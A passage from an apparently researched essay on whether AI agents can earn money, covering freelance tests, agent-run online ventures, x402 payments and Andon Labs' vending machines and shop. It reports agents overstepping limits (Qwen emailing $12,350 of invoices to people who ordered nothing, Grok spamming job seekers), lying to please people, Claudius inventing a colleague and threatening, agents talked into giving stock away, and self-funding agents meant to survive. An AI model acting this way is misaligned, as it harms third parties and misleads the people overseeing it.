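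Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video and accused Cognition of lying about it. He called Devin's work "kind of impressive", but it did not meet the client's request, and the video did not show anyone paying for it. The person who had posted the job later made a video about Devin's mistakes. Of the six steps, Devin would have failed at acceptance, and the demonstration offers no evidence about bidding or payout.

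Independent users had mixed results with the finished product, which cost $500 a month. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, a team at the research company Answer.AI reports giving it 20 tasks, of which 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. The team could find no pattern in which tasks succeeded. An agent that succeeds at 15% of tasks can still be useful if its operator knows which jobs to take. Otherwise, it has to accept work from about seven clients for each one it satisfies.

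### XBOW's security bounties

Security bounties avoid several of these obstacles. On the website HackerOne, companies offer payments to outsiders who report flaws in their software. The outsiders do not have to win a contract first, and the company can often confirm a flaw by repeating the steps in the report. Reputation therefore matters less, and acceptance depends less on taste than with a logo or a floor plan.

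In 2025 an AI system built by XBOW, a security company, reached the top of HackerOne's ranking for the United States after submitting more than a thousand reports of security flaws. The system searched for the flaws by itself, and XBOW used automatic checks to try to confirm each one. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission because HackerOne has rules about automated tools.

Platform rules, rather than a lack of skill, kept the agent from completing the process alone. The review may also have mattered commercially, since companies soon lose patience with bug hunters who send false alarms. XBOW opened the account and received the bounties.

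This is the strongest case of agents doing work that outside customers pay for. But HackerOne's ranking is based on reputation points, so it doesn't measure net earnings. Calculating those would require subtracting computing costs and the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its reports from the bounties.

### The missing case of 2026

By 2026 an ordinary person could give an agent a browser and tell it to look for work. Qu and colleagues write that users have begun to try this with OpenClaw, but they find limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long. They also mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That money was advertising-style income from a platform, not payment from a client.

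Well-documented cases of an agent finding a client, doing the job and collecting the fee are hard to find, even for 2026. Some may have gone unreported, because an operator who described one in detail might be admitting to a breach of the platform's rules, and a client who was happy with the work would have no reason to ask who did it. A convincing account would need the payment records, the number of failed bids, and a log of every time a person stepped in.

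People sell a lot of work done by AI under their own names. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr use AI tools. The freelancers provide the account, the ratings and the promise to fix mistakes, and they keep the money.

### What one job would earn

The results above are enough for a rough estimate of an agent's net earnings per job:

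net earnings = a × p × (1 − f) − c − h

Here *a* is the share of attempts that clients accept, *p* the price, *f* the platform's fee, *c* the computing cost and *h* the cost of a human check. I assume a fee of 10% and a checker who costs $25 an hour and needs 11.4 minutes per check, as the evaluators of the Remote Labor Index did.

The table's first column covers the index's median project, using Fable 5's acceptance rate and its full spending cap. The second covers a simple web or software job, using Claude Sonnet 4's success rate without feedback. The job's $100 price and $2 computing cost are guesses.

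| | Median Remote Labor Index project | Simple web or software job |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 | $100 |
| Price after the fee | $180 | $90 |
| Share accepted | 15.8% | 68% |
| Expected income | $28.44 | $61.20 |
| Computing | $150 | $2 |
| Human check | $4.75 | $4.75 |
| **Net earnings per job** | **−$126.31** | **$54.45** |

The agent loses a lot of money if it takes every kind of freelance project. It would have to keep its computing cost below about $24 to break even on the first job. The simple software job is profitable, so the choice of work matters more than any other factor in the table.

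Human help can also pay for itself. Yi and colleagues compare two ways of doing a job by dividing the difference in cost by the difference in success rate. The more expensive way is better if the job is worth more than the result. Expert feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these jobs from 68% to 84%. If a round of feedback costs $20 and only the 32% of jobs that fail need one, the average extra cost is $6.40 per job. Dividing that by the 0.16 gain in success rate gives a threshold of $40. The agent receives $90 for a success, so the feedback is worth buying, and net earnings rise to about $62.

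The calculation still omits the cost of finding work. Suppose the agent wins one bid in ten, each bid costs $2, and the operator spends an hour per job managing the account and dealing with the client. That adds $45 in costs per job, $20 for bids and $25 for the operator's time, and leaves about $17. If the agent could do the operator's work too, net earnings would more than double, but the tests don't cover that work.

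Even with feedback, about one client in six gets nothing usable. The formula counts those jobs as unpaid but leaves out the bad reviews that some of them would bring, which would lower the agent's chances in later bids.

### Clients who no longer need a freelancer

The small jobs that look profitable for an agent are also becoming scarcer. Huxiu reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. A client who once paid $50 for a translation, for example, can now get one from a chatbot. Entry-level jobs on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

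Jobs that involve AI are growing, but pay is falling in some categories. On Upwork, the number of contracts in generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while their average pay fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work than others. An agent's chances of earning from these projects depend on whether they resemble the self-contained ones in the tests. Larger projects usually involve more discussion with the client, which the Remote Labor Index excludes.

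All this counts against the easy-money view, although agents can already do work worth paying for and their skill is improving fast. An agent that does a $100 job for $2 has a price advantage only over human freelancers. The client can run the same model for the same $2, so the price should fall even if few other agents compete for the job. A client would still pay extra for somebody who understands a vague request, checks the result and takes responsibility if it's wrong. In the cases so far, people have done most of that work.

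## Online ventures: whether agents can find customers and cover their own costs

An agent that starts an online business has to decide what to sell and then find buyers. Tests of freelance skill cover neither, because a freelance client already has a job and a budget. Finding buyers has turned out to be the much harder part. By 2026 an agent could make a product, build a website and connect a payment service within a few days, and then wait weeks for its first sale.

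In the best-known early attempt, in March 2023, Jackson Greathouse Fall gave GPT-4 the name HustleGPT and a budget of $100, asked it to make as much money as it could, and carried out its instructions himself. His posts about the project attracted readers and investors. The investors' money has to be counted separately from sales. If an investor pays $500 for 2% of such a project, the project has $500 more in the bank and a paper value of $25,000, but it still hasn't sold anything. The investor may be betting on the model's business sense or on the publicity around the project.

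### An audience that came to watch

The AI Village is a project of the website AI Digest in which several models pursue a shared goal on the open internet while people watch. In 2025 the goal was to raise money for charity, and the agents raised about $2,000. A year later AI Digest repeated the exercise with newer models and a similar number of hours. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the newer agents raised $510.

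The newer agents did more impressive work, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow along, and viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. In the first year, viewers also prodded and helped the agents in their chat. By 2026 only agents could use the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

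The 2026 agents also advertised mostly to other AIs. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 struggled to reach ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds the year before.

The closed chat coincided with the fading novelty, so it is impossible to say how much each reduced donations. Two fundraisers are also a small sample, and a few generous donors could account for most of the difference. Still, the better models attracted smaller gifts, as with the agent tokens, which is the opposite of what the easy-money view implied.

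In the summer of 2025, four models in the Village each had to open a merchandise store and compete to make the most profit. They used print-on-demand companies, which print a T-shirt or sticker only after a customer orders it, so the stores needed no stock. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, according to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), the log entry for the days after the contest.

AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a warning about possible inaccuracies, reports 40 orders for Opus, eight for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none for OpenAI's o3. Opus's profit works out at about $3 per order. The summary also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro never managed to list a product, but the title of Gemini's own account, AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, suggests otherwise.

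People helped the agents throughout. An organiser lent them his details for identity checks, and viewers solved CAPTCHAs. Opus spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed broken, until a viewer pointed out that the store's name was too long. Viewers also misled the agents with invented market news, including a 225% surge in squirrel merchandise, and the agents changed their designs in response.

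Many of the other failures were basic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent messages to an influencer at a nonexistent address, and its advertising campaign never started. Reddit's filters removed every post o3 attempted. After the contest, the agents discovered that their T-shirts had been available in only one size.

Opus seems to have won largely by volume. It published more than 25 promotional articles on a site it had found that did not ask for an email address. One series claimed that customers were getting a mysterious 38.5% discount. o3 tested the checkout, found no discount and published a correction, which Opus then used as further publicity.

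The $126 came from sales, so it is better evidence than the donations. But Opus's first order was for AI Village stickers, which few people would want unless they already followed the project. The profit also leaves out the cost of running the model and the hours staff and viewers put in.

### Shops without an audience

Running Unattended is a cleaner test, because its agent started with no followers and little help. The agent, Tally, has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes how a human opened the accounts that an AI cannot legally open, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back. Tally works in scheduled sessions and remembers only what it has written in text files. Its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be a person.

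Tally's first product was a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. On its second day, it came across another AI business that sold similar kits. That business had been running for about 200 days, and its site still showed no revenue.

On day 11 Tally scored 27 ideas for a replacement and chose shader packs for the game engine Godot. Shaders are small programs that produce visual effects. Similar packs were already selling, and buyers seemed willing to accept work made with AI. Within three days Tally had built a free pack and a paid one with a minimum price of $6, and tested both in two versions of Godot.

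Running Unattended's *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026) gives the latest results, from 12 October 2026, day 15. Tally had no revenue and had spent none of its $100. The site had 61 visitors in the second week, and the page for the shader packs had 19 views. Two strangers opened the checkout and left without paying. Tally suspects that a notice saying the download would arrive by email "within a few hours" put them off, but two people are too few to confirm this.

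Tally was delayed partly because it depended on its owner. The marketplace itch.io blocked Tally's browser at sign-up, so only the owner could open an account, and he had stopped answering messages after day 2. But Tally also wasted much of its time. Its sessions were supposed to last an hour, but the median was about four minutes. Tally usually stopped early because it had concluded that the remaining work had to wait for the owner.

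Tally now calls the $10,000 target out of reach and gives $0 to $500 as a realistic range for the remaining 45 days. At $6 a pack, reaching the target would take 1,667 sales. If one visitor in 50 bought a pack, that would require about 83,000 visitors, or 26 years of traffic at the second week's rate.

A few other agents have made sales, according to the people who run them or to blogs written in the agents' own voices.

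- samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, reports a single contract in 79 days. A client paid the agent $50 to build a bot in its second week, and nobody has paid it since.
- agenthustler (2026), in *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, describes an agent on a very small server that woke every two hours to build and promote products. Its first revenue, $6.74, came after 41 days and more than 200 runs.
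- The newsletter Operation Talon reports that Talon, an agent running on OpenClaw, published over 20 digital products and made its first sale, for $29, on day 8. The buyer found the product without any promotion.

Nobody outside these projects has confirmed the figures. They are small enough to be believable, since someone inventing a success would probably claim more. Some operators report larger sums, but those with a newsletter or course to sell gain readers from reporting a success, and sometimes from an entertaining failure.

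The operators' conclusions should be treated more cautiously than their figures. Talon's only sale was a "playbook", a set of step-by-step instructions, and the newsletter inferred from it that playbooks outsell everything else. Tally had also started with a playbook. People buy guides to running a money-making agent because they believe such agents make money, but most of the agents selling these guides do not make money themselves.

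### Seven models, $300 each and no customers

These small projects may have failed because their agents were badly equipped. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test of well-equipped agents. Seven recent models each received their own computer, browsing tools that could get past CAPTCHAs, an email address, a bank account holding $300 and an account with the payment company Stripe. Each model had 72 hours and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

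Together, the agents took 27,053 actions and sent 2,797 emails. They attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents spent about $360 from their bank accounts, and Bottleneck Labs spent about another $2,800 on calls to the models.

GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and sent 20 messages to potential customers, none of whom replied. Grok built a service for rewriting CVs and collected hundreds of addresses from threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. It wrote to job seekers so often that one of them started a public thread to complain.

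Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of public software projects. After its email providers cut it off for sending too many emails, it found that Stripe emails invoices to customers automatically, and used this to send 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to people who had not ordered anything. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok did the same with invoices totalling $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs when it found out, and cancelled the invoices.

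The invoices were the most likely way for any of the seven agents to get money. They averaged $247, and if one recipient in 50 had paid by mistake, Qwen would have had the best result. But $247 is still less than the roughly $450 it cost to run and supply the average agent in the test, and the recipient could have demanded a refund.

Talon's first sale took eight days and agenthustler's took 41, so earning nothing in a three-day trial is weak evidence of what these models would have earned in two months. The agents' behavior is more informative. Several followed different plans, but all the plans depended on strangers reading a message from an unknown sender. The argument that an AI could easily make money relies on it having many ways to do so. The ways tried here shared an obstacle, and all of them failed.

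Nearly every agent also chose to sleep for most of its time. Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. This inactivity resembles Tally's four-minute sessions and suggests that the agents ran out of ideas well before they ran out of time or money.

### Income and computing cost per day

For an agent with an online shop, a simpler version of the break-even condition from Qu and colleagues shows where the difficulty lies:

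n × q × m ≥ c

Here *n* is the number of visitors per day, *q* the share who buy, *m* the money left from each sale after fees and materials, and *c* the daily cost of computing.

Take an agent that runs around the clock at a dollar an hour, so that *c* is $24. If it keeps $6 from each sale and 2% of visitors buy, it needs

n = 24 / (0.02 × 6) = 200 visitors a day.

Tally had about nine a day in its second week. Nine would be just enough for an agent with computing costs of $1 a day, which is conceivable for a cheap model that wakes up briefly a few times. But 2% may be too hopeful. Tally's site had 131 visitors in two weeks without a sale. If each had a 2% chance of buying, a run of 131 refusals would happen only about 7% of the time. (Some of the 131 were probably the same people returning, and most of them never saw the shader packs.)

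The next table compares the reported incomes with that $24 a day.

| Agent | Days | Income | Income per day | Share of $24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, merchandise | 20 | $126 | $6.30 | 26% |
| Talon | 8 | $29 | $3.63 | 15% |
| samiopenlife | 79 | $50 | $0.63 | 3% |
| agenthustler's agent | 41 | $6.74 | $0.16 | 0.7% |
| Tally | 14 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | 3 | $0 | $0 | 0% |

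The yardstick is too high for agents that ran for only part of each day, such as Opus. However, the figures for Talon and agenthustler's agent stop at the first sale, which makes both agents look better than they should. A fairer average would include the weeks afterwards.

The real costs are known for two of the cases. samiopenlife had a budget of $30 a day and earned 63 cents. Bottleneck Labs' agents cost about $133 a day each in model calls, more than five times the yardstick of a dollar an hour, and another $17 in purchases. Qu and colleagues complain that tests seldom measure an agent's revenue and expenses together. This matters because an agent that earned $100 a day would make a large profit if it cost a dollar an hour to run, but would lose money at Bottleneck Labs' rate.

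Computing keeps getting cheaper, so part of this gap should close even if agents get no better at selling. samiopenlife's costs would have to fall by 98% before 63 cents a day covered them. That is conceivable, given how quickly prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen. But rivals and clients would get the same low prices, as with freelance work.

### Automaton and the empty wallet

For most of these agents, the operator covers any losses. Automaton removes that subsidy. Sigil Wen, who announced it in February 2026, called it the first AI that "earns its existence", copies itself and improves itself without a human. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, an Automaton starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, from which it has to pay for its servers and model calls. It may create products, launch websites and sell services. It stops if the balance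 reaches zero, and if it makes a profit, it can start a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet.

Wen's announcement described a design, not a record of income.

How long such an agent lasts depends on its balance B, its daily cost c and its daily revenue r:

days left = B / (c − r)

With $100, costs of $30 a day and samiopenlife's income of 63 cents, an agent would last 3.4 days. Doubling its income would add less than two hours. Halving its computing would let it last seven days. At incomes this low, an agent should therefore reduce its computing before trying to increase sales if it is to keep running. This is a problem for an experiment meant to produce enterprising agents, since an agent that hardly runs will find few customers.

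Copying an agent that loses money makes the money run out sooner. Two agents with $50 each last half as long as one agent with $100, unless the second finds customers that the first could not. Only an agent with a steady surplus gains from copies, and at a surplus of $1 a day it would take 100 days to save $100 for another copy.

According to Pplware, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, reacted bluntly to the project. The article paraphrases him as worried that such experiments may give an AI something like a survival instinct.

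There is a good argument for worrying about agents that must cover their own costs, because an agent that stops when its money runs out has a reason to get money first, whatever else it is trying to do. An ordinary agent tends to lose its funding if it loses money or annoys people, but one that earns enough to cover its costs can keep running even if it annoys people.

Still, Bottleneck Labs' agents sent spam and false invoices after a one-line instruction to make money, without any threat to their existence. Threatening to shut agents down when their money runs out might make such behaviour worse, or it might add little to the effect of the instruction. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same goal, with and without the threat, and counting the complaints.

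### Selling to other agents through x402

Since agents are so bad at getting people's attention, they might do better selling to each other. To sell to software, an agent needs a service that works, a price and a quick way to take payment, rather than a persuasive social media post.

The payment protocol x402 provides the last of these. It is named after code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside long ago and hardly anyone used. An agent could use x402 to buy a weather forecast that costs one cent.

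1. The agent asks the forecaster's server for the data.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a permission to transfer one cent in a stablecoin, usually one called USDC. The agent repeats its request with the permission attached.
4. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the permission and carries out the transfer on a blockchain, usually paying the network's fee itself.
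5. The server sends the forecast.

The buyer doesn't need an account with the seller, a card or a contract, and the whole exchange can happen without a person. An agent that sells this way avoids the platform account and payout delay that obstruct freelance work.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a count of about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026, but notes that monthly volume had fallen since a peak in late 2025. Stripe, Google and Visa have backed their own protocols for agent payments, but x402 is by far the most used.

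The request and reply in an x402 payment travel over the ordinary internet, so a blockchain records only a transfer of USDC. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that this transfer looks the same as any other made with a signed permission, including those unrelated to x402. Counting transfers by their form alone therefore gives an upper limit on the number of x402 payments, and it doesn't show whether the buyer and seller are the same person.

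Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) addressed that second problem in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* They collected 136.7 million x402 payments made from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, one of the two main blockchains for the protocol. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. The researchers traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went next, to see whether it ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets it started in. They could not tell honest buyers from dishonest ones by their payment habits, because real agents also pay tiny, identical sums at all hours.

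| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group that they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

About 85% of the payments stayed with the payer or inside a group of linked wallets. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in about two weeks. Another operator sent $415,765 through 31.6 million payments to its own hub, then returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the payments.

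People can do this at almost no cost because the facilitator pays the network fee and the money comes back to them. They may want to because public rankings sort services by number of transactions, and stories about growing traffic can raise the price of some tokens. Traffic had its biggest lasting fall when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, although some large operators were winding down at about the same time.

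Ling and colleagues caution that the second row of the table could contain genuine business, because a group of linked wallets may belong to a company that manages wallets for many real customers and settles among them. They put independent trade between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount that the records do not prove to be circular. The lower figure comes to $671 a day for all the named services together.

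Most sellers earned very little. Of the 624 sellers in the main catalogue that had ever received a payment, half had taken in less than $4 in total, and only 97 had reached $100.

AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* is more recent and also covers services outside x402. On 2 December 2026 it counted 96,056 services with measured use. Calls to these services over the previous 30 days were worth $74,931 at list price, an average of about 78 cents per service. The top three accounted for 75% of that total, and the others averaged 19 cents each.

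Even these sums are only estimates of revenue. AgentMarketIndex multiplies the number of calls by the published price, so it counts free trials, discounted calls and sellers' tests of their own services as full-price sales. Many of the sellers are presumably ordinary companies with a data feed or a program that agents can use, so their income doesn't show whether an agent can run a business.

A simple service doesn't need a language model running all day, so its costs can be far below $24, but 78 cents a month would not pay for even a small server. A service priced at two cents a call would need 36,000 paid calls a month, or one every 72 seconds, to cover an agent that costs a dollar an hour. At least two of the services in the index had more calls than that, according to the providers' own servers.

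## Shops and vending machines: whether agents can run a business at a profit

The online ventures failed mainly for lack of buyers. A snack fridge in an office has buyers from the first day because staff walk past it and get hungry. Anthropic and Andon Labs started with an agent running such a fridge in 2025. Andon Labs has since opened a shop and a café on ordinary streets, where an agent has to attract customers, as the online ventures did.

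### A fridge in Anthropic's lunchroom

Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was in charge of a shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Vending Market Watch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025) quotes the instruction given to Claudius to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers.

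Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on Slack, the office's messaging platform. It also had an email tool for ordering stock and asking for physical help, but the emails went only to Andon Labs. Andon staff posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and filled the shelves themselves. The test therefore did not show whether a real wholesaler would have dealt with Claudius.

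Pricing was its worst subject. Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If an item costs *k* and the shop adds a markup *m*, the discounted price is

k × (1 + m) × 0.75

which is less than *k* whenever the markup is below a third. The discount thus turned every item with a smaller markup into a loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed, announced the end of discount codes, and was offering them again within days. It could evidently follow the argument, so a lack of intelligence doesn't fully explain the mistake.

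One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to this purchase. Claudius also missed a chance to make $85 when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It replied that it would bear the request in mind.

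For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. If a stranger had been using that account name, they would have received the money.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When a real employee said there was no such person, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees reminded it that it was a language model, it tried many times to email Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

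Anthropic doesn't know what caused the confusion. It probably cost little money, but an owner can't plan for it the way a shop plans for theft or spoiled food.

### A Cybertruck for one dollar

Other offices also got machines. By late August 2025 there were seven, run by agents on six models, and over 500 people had used them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at more than $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, and states that no agent had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by the company's staff.

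The report's most expensive example is a "Happy Hour" at which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1. One customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. The sale also included store credit, and each dollar bought $50 of it. Another customer asked for a thousand of these credits for $1,000. The agent first offered $1,000 of credit, which would have been harmless, but raised the figure to $50,000 when the customer told it to redo the sum. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

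The agent eventually worked out that its orders would cost about $493,000 to fill and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. No large sum was really at risk, because the customers were office workers having fun, and several people tried to fool the machines every day. But the credit alone was more than three times the seven machines' total sales to date, and a shop with ordinary customers might have had to honour some of it.

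Andon Labs also looked for signs that the agents wanted money or power for its own sake. The agents tried to enter new markets and win customers, as their job required, but none refused maintenance or resisted being shut down. They did lie, and in nearly all the cases Andon Labs found, an agent made something up to please the person it was talking to. For example, an agent running on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and supplied technical details when a founder questioned it.

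### New tools and a manager for Claudius

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It got software for tracking customers, an inventory list that showed what each item had cost, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could also send payment links to collect customers' money before ordering items. It still could not pay suppliers itself and had to ask a person before every purchase.

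Two more agents joined the business. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets and approved financial decisions, and Clothius designed T-shirts and other custom goods.

Weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. But Anthropic conceded that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

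One of the most helpful changes was requiring Claudius to check the cost and delivery time before quoting a price for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic. Clothius also succeeded, perhaps because its work was clearly separate, and many of its products made a decent margin. Even some of the metal cubes became profitable, though this was easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

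Cash, the chief executive, may have done more harm than good. After it took over, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, whereas a refund costs it $10, so a few extra refunds can cancel the savings from many refused discounts. Cash also approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had the same tendency to be lenient. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence".

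Cash reported in one message that the business had reached $2,649.20 of its $15,000 revenue target for the quarter, or 17.7%. Cash gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little. Cash had ruled out margins below 50%. At a 50% margin, meeting the target would leave $7,500 after paying for stock. At the yardstick of a dollar an hour, computing for the quarter would cost about $2,200, and the remaining $5,300 would pay for a little over two hours of human help a day at $25 an hour. Sales of $2,649.20 would leave about $1,325, which would not cover the computing. The quarter was not over when Cash wrote, so the final result may have been much better.

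This is the closest we have to a direct test of the moving-limits view, and the losses did shrink, as expected under that view. But the tools, model, procedures and products all changed at about the same time, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell which change reduced the losses.

It is also unclear whether people did less. Anthropic writes that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, both to deliver goods and to get them out of awkward deals. Claudius and Cash were once ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Andon Labs has charged its agents a fee for physical work, so the accounts may include some of the labour, but they presumably leave out the cost of the programming and of rescuing the agents from bad deals. The business also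 paid no rent for the lunchroom space where its fridge stood.

### Seventy journalists against one machine

When Anthropic's staff grew bored with tricking Claudius, the company lent a machine to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, the agent started with $1,000 and later got permission to place orders of up to $80 on its own.

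The agent turned down improper requests at first. Then about 70 journalists joined its Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded it over about 140 messages to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All". Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, according to the passage of the *Journal*'s article in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. It gave away a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing purposes", and it had also ordered a live fish. The headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

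A PlayStation costs several times $80, so a person presumably approved that order. Human approval protects a business only if the person approving wants to protect it, and here everybody was curious to see what would happen. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) introduced the experiment by warning listeners not to rush to hire such a bot, but this machine's customers were paid to write about breaking it, which is unusual for a vending machine.

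Still, sending 140 messages is not much work to get a games console. If each message had a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 140 would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76%. This is only an illustration, since real attempts build on one another, but it shows why an agent that talks to the public all day needs to be far more reliable than one that usually refuses.

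Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, believes the office machine has since overcome most of these problems. He told Fortune (2026) in June that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could now do much better. His claim is plausible for a fridge with no rent and loyal customers, and if true, it would be good evidence for the view that the limits are moving. Confirming it would require accounts that include the hours people worked.

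### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a real shop on 10 April 2026, on Union Street in San Francisco's expensive Cow Hollow district. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, a phone line, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and watches the shop through security cameras.

The shop manager Luna chose the shop's name, stock, prices and opening hours. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. It also advertised jobs, held interviews (without always mentioning that it was an AI) and hired two shop assistants. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on reporting by *The New York Times*, gives their pay as $22 to $24 an hour.

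In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, the shop manager Luna lists orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved beforehand. Luna had much more freedom to place orders than Claudius had in Project Vend, where it had to ask for approval every time.

The mistakes were mostly in stock and staffing. Luna kept ordering candles in every size and scent. It ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale. Errors in the rota closed the shop for several days. There were no price tags, so a customer who wanted to know the price of a mug had to pick up a phone and ask. (It was $28.)

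### Was the shop ever profitable?

On 22 April Axel Backlund, the other founder, said of Luna that "now she is making a profit" (Pena, 2026, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*). A week later Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) called the shop "reportedly profitable".

Other reports from the same days contradict him. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) had reported no profit the day before. Bloomberg reported a loss of about $13,000, according to a summary on the Ukrainian site Bzh.life. According to an early account in Particle's *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*, the founders spent roughly $15,000 on stock and took in about $2,000 in sales.

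Those last two figures differ by exactly $13,000, so the reported loss may just be spending on stock minus sales. If so, it includes the cost of unsold stock and leaves out rent. Backlund may have meant that Luna was selling goods for more than they had cost. But even if the whole $2,000 had been profit, it would have covered eight days of the $7,500 monthly rent.

Luna forecast that the shop would be in profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. They were right, as the shop had still not made a profit in mid-August, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A month later, a reporter from the local news site SFGate visited the shop, where screens display the accounts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the reporter's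 account that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

Even the $60,000 balance may make the business look healthier than it is. Rent alone would use up $100,000 in about 13 months, and the full lease commits Andon Labs to $270,000. Two assistants working 40 hours a week at $23 an hour cost about $8,000 a month. Over the five months to mid-September, rent and wages total about $77,500, before any spending on stock, painters or computing, yet the balance fell by only $40,000. Sales can't plausibly have made up the difference if they didn't even cover the computing. Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills from another account, and these may well include the wages, since it formally employs the staff. If so, the actual loss could be about twice the $40,000 shown.

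Luna calculated that the shop needs about $500 a day in sales to break even. If goods cost half their selling price, that leaves $7,500 a month, only enough to cover the rent. Paying the two assistants as well would take about $1,030 a day in sales. The SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found nobody else in the shop.

### Who runs Andon Market

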